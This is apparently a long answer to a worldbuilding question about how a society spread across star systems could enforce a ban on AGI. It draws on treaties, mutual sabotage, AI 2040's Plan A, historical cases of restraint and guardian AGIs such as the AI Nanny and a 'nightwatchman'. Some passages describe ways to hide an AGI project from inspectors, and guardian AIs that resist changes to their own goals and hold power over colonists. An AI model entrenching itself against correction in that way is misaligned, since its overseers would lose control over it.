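Treaties such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted can reduce each side's fear that others are cheating, if the sides can check on one another. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists training runs, safety tests, uses of AI and amounts of compute as things it could cover.

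A ban requires each government to prove that it has no secret project, and even an honest government may be unable to do so. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could wreck a deal that both the United States and China wanted. If China had lost track of its smuggled chips, it could not show that none were in a secret data centre. Colonies would need good records of their own hardware long before signing a ban.

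The developer in the lead has the least reason to sign a treaty, so one is probably easiest to agree on before anyone is clearly ahead, or when several governments each believe they are losing.

In a discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that governments that fear AI will agree to a stricter limit, but each can still gain power by secretly going slightly beyond it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. Both are surely right about some countries, but a ban across 100 colonies has to work even on the colonies least likely to keep their word.

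Sanctions between stars would be weak. Colonies exchange hardly any goods, so they could punish an offender mainly by withholding information, such as new medicines, designs and scientific results. A young colony might depend on these, but a colony with an AGI could soon do more research than it had lost. It would also have the most valuable information to sell, so each of the other 99 colonies would be tempted to keep trading with it. An embargo could do much more damage within one star system, where people depend on each other for food, fuel and spare parts.

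### Sharing the gains from permitted AI

A society can also reward compliance. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a precedent, because it offers countries help with nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons. An equivalent for AGI would give the best narrow AI for medicine, farming and engineering to every colony that accepted inspections.

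The offer works only if the society can withdraw it. A colony that has received a program can keep using it after breaking the ban, so the society should provide the benefits as a steady supply of new designs and updates. Even then, the offer has to compete with a very large G. If permitted AI raised every law-abiding colony's growth from 3% to 10%, the AGI colony in the example would need about 27 years instead of 20 to match the others.

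Narrow AI may even increase the temptation to build AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that as more tasks become automated, the remaining ones increasingly require the adaptability that narrow systems lack. A firm that has automated 95% of its work has an obvious use for a machine that can do the last 5%. Sharing the gains therefore seems more useful for keeping governments inside the inspection system than for deterring a company that has already bought everything the law allows.

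### Mutual sabotage

Rivals could also enforce the ban on each other without a shared commitment to it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this for today's great powers, in which a state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers won't attack each other because both sides would be destroyed.

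The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out how far a project had got. Agents or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training runs, and if that failed, rivals could openly attack its computers or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack is less likely to start a war. They think states already face this threat, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

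MAIM suits the poster's assumptions unusually well because it requires neither a central government nor agreement about whether AGI is wrong. Even a state that wants its own AGI has a selfish reason to sabotage its neighbour's.

It is less certain whether developers would believe the threat. Radar can detect a nuclear missile, but nothing comparable shows that an AI project has become too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a later scheme that relies on a similar threat, compares the situation to a nuclear standoff in which a panel of quarrelling experts has to decide whether the missiles have been launched. A government might attack a harmless project, or wait for better evidence until it was too late. A developer could also bury its computers, spread them over many sites or build them where no rival could reach them.

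Sabotage mostly delays developers, since they can repair the damage and try again. If they make 100 serious attempts over the centuries, each act of sabotage must have about a 99.9% chance of working for the society to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress that could begin once AI automates AI research. Companies must publish their research methods, which lets other firms and countries catch up. Inspectors find what Astral Codex Ten estimates to be about 98.5% of existing chips, and both sides monitor the data centres that house them.

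Under Plan A, the countries pause development in the mid-2030s, once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. They then build superintelligence around 2040. The plan would therefore create AGI within about ten years, so a society with a permanent ban could borrow only its enforcement methods.

The authors chose delay because they doubt that a prohibition would last. As Axios' *First look* puts their position, people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives three main reasons:

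- Treaties lapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades between them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- The hidden 1.5% of chips might be enough for a secret project to start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years.
- Chips and algorithms improve, so that eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI.

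Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. Kokotajlo also argues that the open projects can stay ahead of a secret one if they keep advancing, and that human-level AI would bring huge economic benefits. He says he might support a long shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable.

These reasons apply even more strongly to a ban that has to last 300 years. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a longer halt could work if governments destroyed the chip factories and the machines that equip them, because rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed treaty. Over a century, the great powers might also become as friendly as France and Germany have become since 1926.

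An author of the plan agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips in a world where nobody else had any. The commenter replied that most such chips wear out in about five years and that spies would probably discover the project. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain. In three or four of the roughly 100 simulation games the team has run, players agreed to shut AI down while the United States or China kept a small secret project going.

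Plan A deters cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips need codes from the United States. The United States also builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China builds its new ones in a country such as Canada. Each side can then seize or wreck the other's computers without attacking its homeland.

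Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that either side would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would, under Plan A, stop it from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would then destroy that country's computers too. The country would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace the cheat's computers, and these would by then make up most of the economy. A president might therefore prefer to join the race rather than punish the cheat.

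The delay could be fatal, because the plan lets computing power grow about 10,000-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might then take as little as a day. It suggests letting highly reliable AI decide when to bomb the data centres, without human approval. A society that bans AGI would have to trust a narrow AI system with that decision.

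The scheme becomes even harder with more parties. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could disable all of them alone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the countries hosting the data centres would bargain for their own exemptions and guarantees. With 100 colonies, there would be 4,950 pairs of governments, and the two governments in each pair might want a say over each other's computers.

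The plan also lacks a procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything, as *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out. In one episode, the American and Chinese presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. An author replied that even this would be better than the present situation. This kind of argument would not work between leaders who have to wait years for each other's answers.

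Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%.

### Taboo and religion

People also obey rules when nobody is watching. If building an AGI would horrify a developer, that horror acts as an extra penalty, M, and the developer complies when qF + M > G. M does not depend on detection, so it still deters colonists who keep this attitude, even 30 light-years from the nearest inspector. The religious ban in Frank Herbert's *Dune* is the best-known fictional example of such a taboo.

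A taboo also turns a developer's staff into possible informers. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% for a project with 100 staff, but only 10% for a project with five. This protection therefore weakens as better tools let smaller teams build an AGI.

Parents and schools have to pass the taboo on for about 12 generations. If each colony has a 5% chance of abandoning it in each generation, about 46 of the 100 colonies will have dropped it by the end. For a 90% chance that all 100 keep it, each colony's chance of abandoning it must be below about 1 in 11,000 per generation. Institutions run by AGI might preserve a doctrine for that long, but a society with a complete ban can't use them.

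Religions have kept some rules for far longer. Many Jewish communities have avoided pork for well over 2,000 years. That rule has survived even though plenty of Jews eat pork, whereas a single engineer who broke a ban on AGI could be enough to end it. Believers would also need to know what the ban covers. A simple rule against thinking machines is easy to remember, but priests in different star systems would soon disagree about whether it applies to a medical adviser or an automatic pilot. They might well split into sects, as the followers of most large religions have.

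A taboo would probably work best as a supplement to inspection. It would make most people unwilling to build an AGI and some willing to report anyone who tries, which would leave inspectors with fewer suspects.

### Three cases of restraint

In several cases, people have given up a technology they could have used. These cases differ in how strong the temptation to use it was and how easily others could detect a breach.

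| Case | Temptation | Visibility of a breach | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong for the Soviet Union, weak for the United States | Low | The Soviet Union never complied |
| Human cloning | Weak | Low unless the maker wants publicity | About 30 years so far |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Weak during a long peace | Fairly high | More than 200 years, but only in part |

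The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

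In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof, and they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. It had stayed hidden for years even though tens of thousands of people worked on it, so the calculation about informers is far too optimistic for a police state. Governments would be more tempted by an AGI than they were by anthrax, and a small computing site would be at least as easy to disguise as a vaccine factory.

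Bans on human cloning appear to have worked. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon banned cloning to produce a child. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that cloning a human is probably possible. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has confirmed a case since.

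But few people have much reason to clone a child. Infertile couples have other options, the procedure often fails, and a clone gives its maker no economic or military advantage. A cloned child would also look like any other, so someone may have broken the ban in secret. Thirty years of restraint under so little pressure is weak evidence that people would forgo AGI.

Japan's restrictions on guns lasted much longer. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the usual account, in which the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops, and warriors went back to swords for over two centuries. These workshops seem very similar to the licensed chip factories that a ban on AGI would need.

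Historians now dispute much of that story. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers owned many to protect crops from wild boar and deer. On this view, Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them, because the country was at peace under a government strong enough to control its rivals and nobody gained much from better guns. Gunmakers also worked in a few known towns, where officials could watch them. The poster's competing colonies have no such peace and no single government.

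The Tokugawa shoguns had also shut out most foreigners, and the arrangement did not last long once they could no longer do so. American warships arrived in 1853, and 15 years later Japanese armies with imported rifles had overthrown the shogunate. If the poster's universe includes aliens, they might arrive with AGI that no human law had covered.

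## Detecting and stopping a breach across star systems

Some developers will probably try to build an AGI however well a society deters them. Enforcers then have to notice the project and stop it, and both take time when news and ships must cross light-years. Enforcers who live in the developer's star system can act much faster, but outsiders cannot easily check on or replace them.

### Looking for heat

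A computer turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat, which eventually leaves the planet as infrared light. In principle, a distant telescope could detect that light. A secret site using one megawatt could run about 1,400 H100 chips and perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. A Sun-like star emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, 400 billion billion times the site's power.

Suppose the site is 10 light-years away and radiates its heat at room temperature. A telescope with a 25-square-metre mirror, about the size of the James Webb Space Telescope's, would collect roughly one photon (particle of light) from the site every year and a half, and about 400 billion photons from the star every second.

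A far larger array of telescopes might pick out one square kilometre of the colony's planet, but a square kilometre of an Earth-like planet already radiates about 240 megawatts into space. The site's one megawatt would add 0.4%, which a passing cloud could easily hide. Astronomers also couldn't tell whether the heat came from computers or ovens. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing distant colonies, similarly notes that computers running one kind of digital mind would probably look the same from space as computers running another.

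Telescopes are more useful for finding structures that capture much of a star's light. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors. Such a structure, now called a Dyson sphere, would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) describes a satellite search that found no nearly complete Dyson sphere around any of 545 Sun-like stars within 82 light-years, well beyond the edge of the poster's society. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) looked for partial spheres that absorb between 1% and 90% of a star's light. Among about 270,000 stars within 326 light-years, at most about 1 in 50,000 could have a sphere 90% complete and near room temperature. The limits are weaker for less complete spheres, because natural sources such as dust also glow in the infrared.

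Even a large infrared signal can be a false alarm. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied seven faint red stars whose extra infrared seemed to be 7% to 17% of their output, and found nothing unusual about the stars that would explain it. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the Webb telescope at two of these stars and found that the infrared came from distant galaxies almost directly behind them. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), searches lack a theory that predicts what a Dyson sphere's waste heat should look like.

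Those two stars are roughly 700 and 900 light-years away. An enforcer watching a colony at 10 light-years would have an easier job, because it would be closer and would have records of the star from before anyone settled there. But a Dyson sphere would appear far too late to serve as a warning. In the earlier example, the colony whose AGI raises its growth to 30% a year overtakes the other 99 after 20 years, but needs about 102 years to use even 1% of the output of a Sun-like star.

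Detection therefore has to be local. Inspectors in the same system can read power meters, count chips and question staff. The search is still hard, because a one-megawatt site uses only a ten-millionth of the power of a colony that runs on 10 trillion watts.

### How long an enforcer has

Suppose a colony creates an AGI at a distance d from the enforcer, and the AGI becomes unbeatable after a time T. Somebody in the colony reports it immediately. The news takes d/c to arrive, where c is the speed of light, and a response at speed v takes d/v to get there. The enforcer can stop the AGI only if

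T > d/c + d/v.

The table gives the right-hand side in years.

| Distance | Ship at 10% of light speed | Probe at 20% | Weapon at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 light-years (Proxima Centauri) | 47 | 26 | 8.5 |
| 10 light-years | 110 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 light-years | 220 | 120 | 40 |
| 30 light-years | 330 | 180 | 60 |

Nobody knows T, but if it were 20 years, ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could protect a region only 1.8 light-years in radius, which would normally contain no other star system. A light-speed weapon such as a laser could protect a region 10 light-years in radius, which would contain about ten systems. To cover a society 30 light-years in radius, the enforcer would need at least 27 such weapons at different stars, and more in practice because their ranges would overlap.

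An earlier warning helps a little. If monitors report an illegal stock of chips 10 years before the AGI exists, the enforcer has 10 more years to act, which extends the reach of a light-speed weapon by five light-years but that of a ship by less than one. The enforcer loses any time that inspectors spend finding the project or that governments spend arguing about it.

Jacob Watts, commenting on Stone's 2025 post about galactic disasters, suggested a network of machine monitors that would alert others to forbidden projects and instantly delete everything else they saw. Stone liked the idea but wondered whether an alert and a response could arrive in time. Stone thought it would work if star systems could communicate almost instantly, which the poster's laws of physics don't allow.

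Another Codidact question, *Is this a reasonable way to enforce a ban on exotic weapons*, proposes a treaty for a society without faster-than-light travel. A system that uses a forbidden weapon has 25 years to defend its conduct. In year 50, every system within 25 light-years broadcasts a verdict. Unless at least two-thirds find the offender not guilty, 25 years later they must all join an attack with five times the offender's energy.

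The timetable doesn't quite work. Two voters on opposite sides of the offender can be 50 light-years apart, so neither would learn the other's year-50 verdict until year 100. To hit the offender in year 75 from 25 light-years away, a voter would have to fire a light-speed weapon in year 50, when it knew only its own verdict. Ships in this setting travel at 70% of light speed, so they would have to leave 11 years before the vote.

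Against an AGI, the treaty would fail even if the votes arrived instantly. About 150 systems lie within 25 light-years. Suppose they all start with equal economies, and the offender's energy use then grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The neighbours can assemble the required five times the offender's energy only during the first 15 years or so. By year 75, they have less than a millionth of what the treaty requires. The treaty also lets everyone keep blueprints for the weapons. That may be reasonable for missiles, but anyone with a complete blueprint for a computer program already has the program.

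Forethought doubts that neighbours would carry out such a punishment. An attack would be dangerous and use a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave attacking to others. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent violations.

### Inspectors and garrisons

The obvious solution is to station inspectors in every colony, with soldiers to back them up. Within one planetary system, news takes hours and ships take months, so a garrison could stop an AGI even if it needed only a year or two to become unbeatable.

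However, the soldiers may change sides. If a garrison 10 light-years from Earth asks for replacements, they arrive 110 years later. By then, the garrison's members will have been born in the colony and have families there. If each garrison had a 1% chance per year of joining the colonists or taking their bribes, about 67% would have done so before replacements could arrive. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, about 10% would have.

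Much shorter distances have caused this problem. In 407 the Roman army in Britain, weeks away from the imperial court, proclaimed one of its own men emperor and followed him to Gaul.

The society could send two garrisons from different colonies and order them to watch each other. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing per year and their failures were independent, the chance that both would fail within 110 years would be about 1%. But their failures wouldn't be independent, because both garrisons would live among the same colonists, and a developer who could offer one of them a share in an AGI could make the other the same offer.

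A garrison also has to grow with the colony it polices. An economy that grows at 3% a year is 26 times larger after 110 years, so a force that was overwhelming on arrival would eventually be too small to control the colony. To grow, the garrison would need local recruits, taxes and factories, which the colonists could withhold to weaken it.

Neighbouring systems could demand regular reports and treat silence as an alarm. This would alert them if the inspectors were suddenly killed, but bribed inspectors could keep sending reassuring reports for decades. Forethought would give the job to an AI guard on every ship, which would have no family ties to the colony but would violate a complete ban on AGI.

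### Controlling ships and spare parts

A garrison can't police colonists who leave without it, so the society also has to control departures. Inspectors would check that each ship carried a garrison and no forbidden equipment. One missed ship could found a colony with no inspectors, which could then send out ships of its own.

Starships are hard to hide. Bringing a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed within a year takes an average of about 14 trillion watts, even with perfect efficiency. That is 14 million times the power of the secret computing site, and would be obvious to anyone in the system. Stone notes that later, faster ships could probably catch up with an early mission. For example, a ship at 5% of light speed would take 200 years to reach a star 10 light-years away, so a ship at 10% could leave almost 100 years later and still arrive first. But later ships could not overtake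 an illegal ship that already travels as fast as the technology allows.

Tiny probes would be easier to launch in secret. A one-gigawatt laser could accelerate a one-gram sail to 20% of light speed in about three hours if all its light hit the sail. One gram is enough for a terabyte of memory, the assumed size of an AGI in the earlier example. But the sail has no brakes, so someone at the destination would have to catch it at 60,000 kilometres per second. Sending the AGI by radio would be simpler, so inspectors would have to control large transmitters as well as ships.

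*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post about whether colonies make humanity safer, points out that a radio transmission needs a willing receiver. The post predicts that some settlers will cut themselves off for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from disasters elsewhere. Such a colony would be fairly safe from an AGI that arrived as a signal. But the enforcer could not observe the colony, and if it built its own AGI, its neighbours might not know.

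A society could also keep colonies dependent on imported parts. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* predicts that a first base on Mars would need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people from Earth, and treats the point at which a settlement becomes self-sustaining as critical. The society could keep colonies short of that point, for example by making an essential component of their life-support machines only near the Sun. It would stop deliveries to any colony that broke the ban.

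Shipments would stop very late. At 10 light-years, news of the breach would take 10 years to reach the supplier, and cargo that had already left would keep arriving for another 100 years. The embargo would therefore take effect 110 years after the breach, the same delay as for a warship. Crews who heard of the breach on the way could refuse to deliver, but they would have nowhere else to go. Meanwhile, the colony's AGI would have a century to work out how to make the part. Dependence on the supplier would also endanger colonies that obeyed the ban, because a war or bankruptcy near the Sun could kill everyone in them.

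### Stone's requirements for a galactic government

Stone's 2025 post lists six requirements for a government that could prevent galaxy-wide disasters and suffering on an astronomical scale:

- It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least along with it.
- Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
- It knows every possible route to such a disaster.
- It can observe any activity that might lead to one.
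- It has the power to stop anyone from causing one.
- It can identify new alien civilisations and either become part of them or work with them.

Stone says that the demands for complete knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and that people might need to build a superintelligence before they settle other stars. Building one would be self-defeating for a society that wants no AGI.

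A human government could partly meet some of these requirements. It could spread with the settlers if it controlled departures, and its garrisons could observe and stop most projects. Knowing every route to an AGI is much harder. Inspectors can't look for a method nobody has thought of, and when someone discovers one, a warning takes up to 60 years to cross the society and might also teach developers the method. No human government has come close to being impossible to overthrow.

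A ban on AGI could work with weaker requirements than Stone's if its enforcers could contain an occasional breach. Stone's requirements also cover disasters such as vacuum decay, where a single failure anywhere destroys everything it reaches.

If the setting has aliens, even a perfect human government could be inadequate. In the later essay, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone says that an enforcer would have to dominate the aliens or negotiate with them, despite sharing no history with them and perhaps having very different values and biology. A society that had stayed small for safety might have little influence over them.

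### Powerful, divergent and abundant

In the same essay, Stone argues that disaster is inevitable when the actors, which may be whole civilisations or single superintelligences, are powerful, divergent and abundant. That is, they can cause a disaster, they act independently with values that drift apart, and they occupy many places. Removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger.

| Condition | How to remove it | Main cost |
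|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Limit the resources each colony may own | Someone has to enforce the limit, at the expense of freedom |
| Divergent | Make all colonies behave alike | A shared flaw could affect all of them |
| Abundant | Settle few systems, or send machines without people | Much of the available space and energy goes unused |

A limit on colonies' resources could make enforcement easier as well as making colonies less powerful. Stone describes an enforcer that alone may exceed the limit, so that it can always defeat a colony that grows too large. The enforcer would have to spread its forces out to respond quickly but keep enough together to win. It might also become corrupt or cause a disaster itself. Without an enforcer, neighbours could agree to act together against any colony that broke the limit. They would have good reason to, since they would also fear being dominated by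 it. But Stone expects that among billions of civilisations, a few would often reject the limit.

Both versions have a gap, because a legal limit leaves most asteroids and nearly all starlight unused, and an AGI could ignore the limit and build with them. The post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders must be able to beat any weapon someone could build from unused resources. If the AGI's colony grew by 30% a year, it would take about nine years to overtake an enforcer ten times the colony's original size. The enforcer would therefore have to watch the empty parts of each system too.

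Commenting on Stone's 2025 post, Toby Ord suggested that most settlements could be incapable of causing a disaster, for instance because their people live in fairly low-tech utopias. Preventing AGI this way would mean allowing only weak computers and no chip factories. Later generations might reject these limits even if the original colonists accepted them.

A society can most easily limit how far its colonies diverge before it founds them. 80,000 Hours warns that getting all of humanity to agree, for example to ban a powerful weapon, could become far harder once groups have settled independently. Large distances would also reduce the pressure to follow neighbours' norms. Stone suggests that one centre could keep identical AI systems everywhere up to date, though the centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. A society without AGI would have to send out laws, textbooks and simpler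 software instead, and rely on people to keep using them.

The poster says that people have settled distant star systems, but not how many. If the society settled only the nearest 20 systems instead of 260, all of them would be within about 13 light-years of the Sun instead of 30. A breach could occur in one-thirteenth as many places, and a light-speed response from the Sun would reach the farthest colony about 25 years after a breach there, instead of 60.

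Stone also considers sending machines to harvest resources with no people around, or moving people into virtual worlds where they can't affect anything outside. Neither fits well with a ban on AGI. Machines that can look after a star system for centuries without help might have to be AGIs, and digital people with ordinary human abilities would count as AGIs.

### Attack and defence between stars

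Many of these measures ultimately depend on force. In 2025 Stone thought attackers would have the advantage, at least once civilisations could use a star's entire energy output, partly because a self-replicating probe could study a system's defences and redesign itself to beat them. Stone acknowledged that this was a minority view and invited counterarguments. By 2026 Stone thought basic physics favours the defender, although the size of the advantage was hard to determine.

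One reason is that defenders can dodge. Lukas Finnveden, replying to the 2025 post, explained that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area from very far away, so defenders can protect things by moving them unpredictably. An attacker 10 light-years away sees a target as it was 10 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 10 years to arrive. If a space habitat changes its speed by only one metre per second just after the light leaves it, it could be about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expects by the time the beam arrives. To be sure of hitting a habitat one kilometre wide, the beam would have to cover over a trillion times the habitat's area.

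The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed an imagined war between two civilisations that control separate galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours compares three ways to attack in his summary of that analysis.

- Lasers arrive without warning, since nothing outruns their light. They can't change course, so they work best against stars, planets and other targets that move predictably.
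- Missiles close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. They give the defender some warning, and the defender only has to blind them or nudge them slightly off course.
- Invasion fleets have to brake. Their exhaust gives them away, and they arrive damaged or short of supplies to fight an enemy with all its industry nearby.

Wiblin says greater distances favour defenders even more, which suggests their advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars. A colony 10 light-years away would have only about 13 months' warning of a missile travelling at 90% of light speed, but 90 years' warning at 10%. To arrest people or inspect computers, an enforcer would have to send ships that stop at the colony, and sending such ships is the least promising of Wiblin's three methods.

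A planet can't move out of a beam's way, but attacking one with light takes an enormous amount of energy. A mirror about 9 kilometres wide could focus visible light onto an Earth-sized planet from 10 light-years away. Doubling the planet's sunlight would then take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 17,000 times the energy supply of a colony that uses 10 trillion watts. To concentrate the beam on a city 10 kilometres across, the enforcer would need an array of mirrors nearly as wide as the Earth. If that beam used the colony's whole energy supply, it would be about 90 times as bright as sunlight and would kill the city's people, but it might not harm a computer deep underground.

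An AGI could move its computers into thousands of small habitats with unpredictable orbits, while most people would probably still live on planets. The available weapons would then threaten the enforcer's own population more than the AGI.

If attack is strong, it helps the AGI as well as the enforcer. An enforcer 10 light-years away could destroy a new AGI 20 years after its creation, but an AGI that built a similar weapon within those 20 years could fire back before the first shot arrived. Colonies would also be tempted to shoot on suspicion, because waiting for proof might be fatal. If each of 100 colonies had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being destroyed by mistake, the society would destroy an average of three innocent colonies in 300 years.

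If defence is strong, an AGI can't easily conquer its neighbours, and a breach may stay within one system. The rest of the society can keep its ban as long as nobody accepts the AGI's transmissions. But strong defence equally protects the colony that broke the ban from the enforcer. Forethought makes this point about colonies that create suffering on a vast scale, which outsiders might be unable to stop. In a comment on Stone's 2025 post, Aviel Parrack imagines a society that sends ships to fight a just war against such a colony and finds that it can do nothing.

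Strong defence also protects whoever already controls a system. A garrison that held the colony's defences before anyone built an AGI could keep out both rescuers and invaders, whether it stayed loyal or changed sides.

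## Using one AGI to prevent others

A guardian AGI is an AGI built to stop the creation of other AGIs. With a copy in every star system, it could act as quickly as a human garrison and would be much harder to bribe. One drawback is that the society would no longer be free of AGI.

### The singleton and the AI Nanny

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can defeat any threat to its position, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom notes that the machine could be almost undetectable in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions. A ban on other AGIs could be one of these conditions.

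A singleton removes the main reason to race, because no developer has to fear that a rival will get an AGI first. But Bostrom warns that with a bad singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket." A singleton removes the usual remedies for bad government. When one state among many fails, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere.

A singleton also has to cover everyone within reach. A government of Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies or aliens could challenge it. The poster's competing colonies therefore have no singleton, and light delay would prevent a single capital from running them all. Identical guardians in every system might come close to being one, since Bostrom thinks even a moral code could form a singleton if everyone adopted and enforced it.

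In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an "AI Nanny" to guard one planet. It would be perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, and it would have access to surveillance systems and robots all over the world. Its designers would program it to prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel expects its greater intelligence to help it recognise dangerous projects early.

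The nanny is temporary and must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. If engineers switched it on in 2100, the handover would come by 2300, so the society would be living under a superintelligence by the poster's date, about 26 years later. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a nanny that holds off superintelligence forever. But one premise of the original argument is that very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable, so it doesn't support a permanent ban.

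The majority rule would also be hard to apply between stars. A nanny 30 light-years from Earth would need 60 years to poll people there. If it consulted only the local colonists, a majority who wanted an AGI could stop it from enforcing the ban.

### How the nightwatchman would work

The nightwatchman that Forethought proposed in August 2026 is meant for many star systems from the start. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The idea appears in passing in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a superintelligence, which would stop the colony from launching probes to seize other people's resources. Forethought's version has five main steps:

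1. People agree on the guard's design and rules before anyone leaves the solar system, even if this delays settlement. Every departing ship then carries a copy.
2. The guard becomes the strongest power in the new colony and stays the strongest. To do so, it may have to watch the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
3. It prevents prohibited activities. For this, it or a trusted delegate probably has to audit how colonists use computing power and other resources.
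4. It lets no ship leave for another star without a further copy on board.
5. It accepts new rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote, and receives warnings about newly discovered dangers.

The guard could also enforce contracts between star systems and perhaps collect taxes. Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves.

Forethought illustrates how distance weakens rulers with Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long. Forethought concedes that a slow ship, or one without self-replicating machines, might be harmless without a guard. But nobody knows how fast or capable a ship must be to pose a danger, and a guard sent later might be unable to catch or overpower the colony.

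The guards must be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all future time, is far below one. If the society accepts 0.01 expected failures across the poster's 260 systems over the next 300 years, each guard can have at most a 1 in 7.8 million chance of failing per year. With the 0.1% yearly chance assumed earlier, human garrisons would change sides in about 67 of the 260 systems over the same period. Forethought says that nobody can build a perfectly reliable guard today, but that backups, error correction and software mathematically proven correct might eventually make it possible.

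### Turning the nightwatchman into a ban

Forethought designed the nightwatchman to prevent a wasteful race for resources, disasters that could destroy a galaxy, and suffering on a vast scale. The design does not ban AGI, and colonists may even build superintelligences as long as the nightwatchman stays in control. A nightwatchman that enforced a ban on AGI would need rules forbidding every AGI except itself, its copies and any AGI it used as a delegate.

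The guard would also have to know what nearly every capable computer was doing, because an AGI might need only a single chip. It would need access to brain scanners, tissue laboratories and fertility clinics too. Forethought hopes that the guard can concentrate on large industrial sites, but that is because the threats it considers, such as ships near the speed of light and weapons that could destroy a galaxy, probably require such sites.

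Timing is also a problem because the poster's society has already settled its systems. If it finished its first guard at the date the poster describes, ships would need up to 300 years to deliver the copies. Radio could send them ten times faster, but the colonists would have to build the computer, run the program and give it control of their defences. Colonies that wanted their own AGI would refuse. A writer could more easily assume that the guards travelled with the first settlers, which means somebody built an AGI before the starships left.

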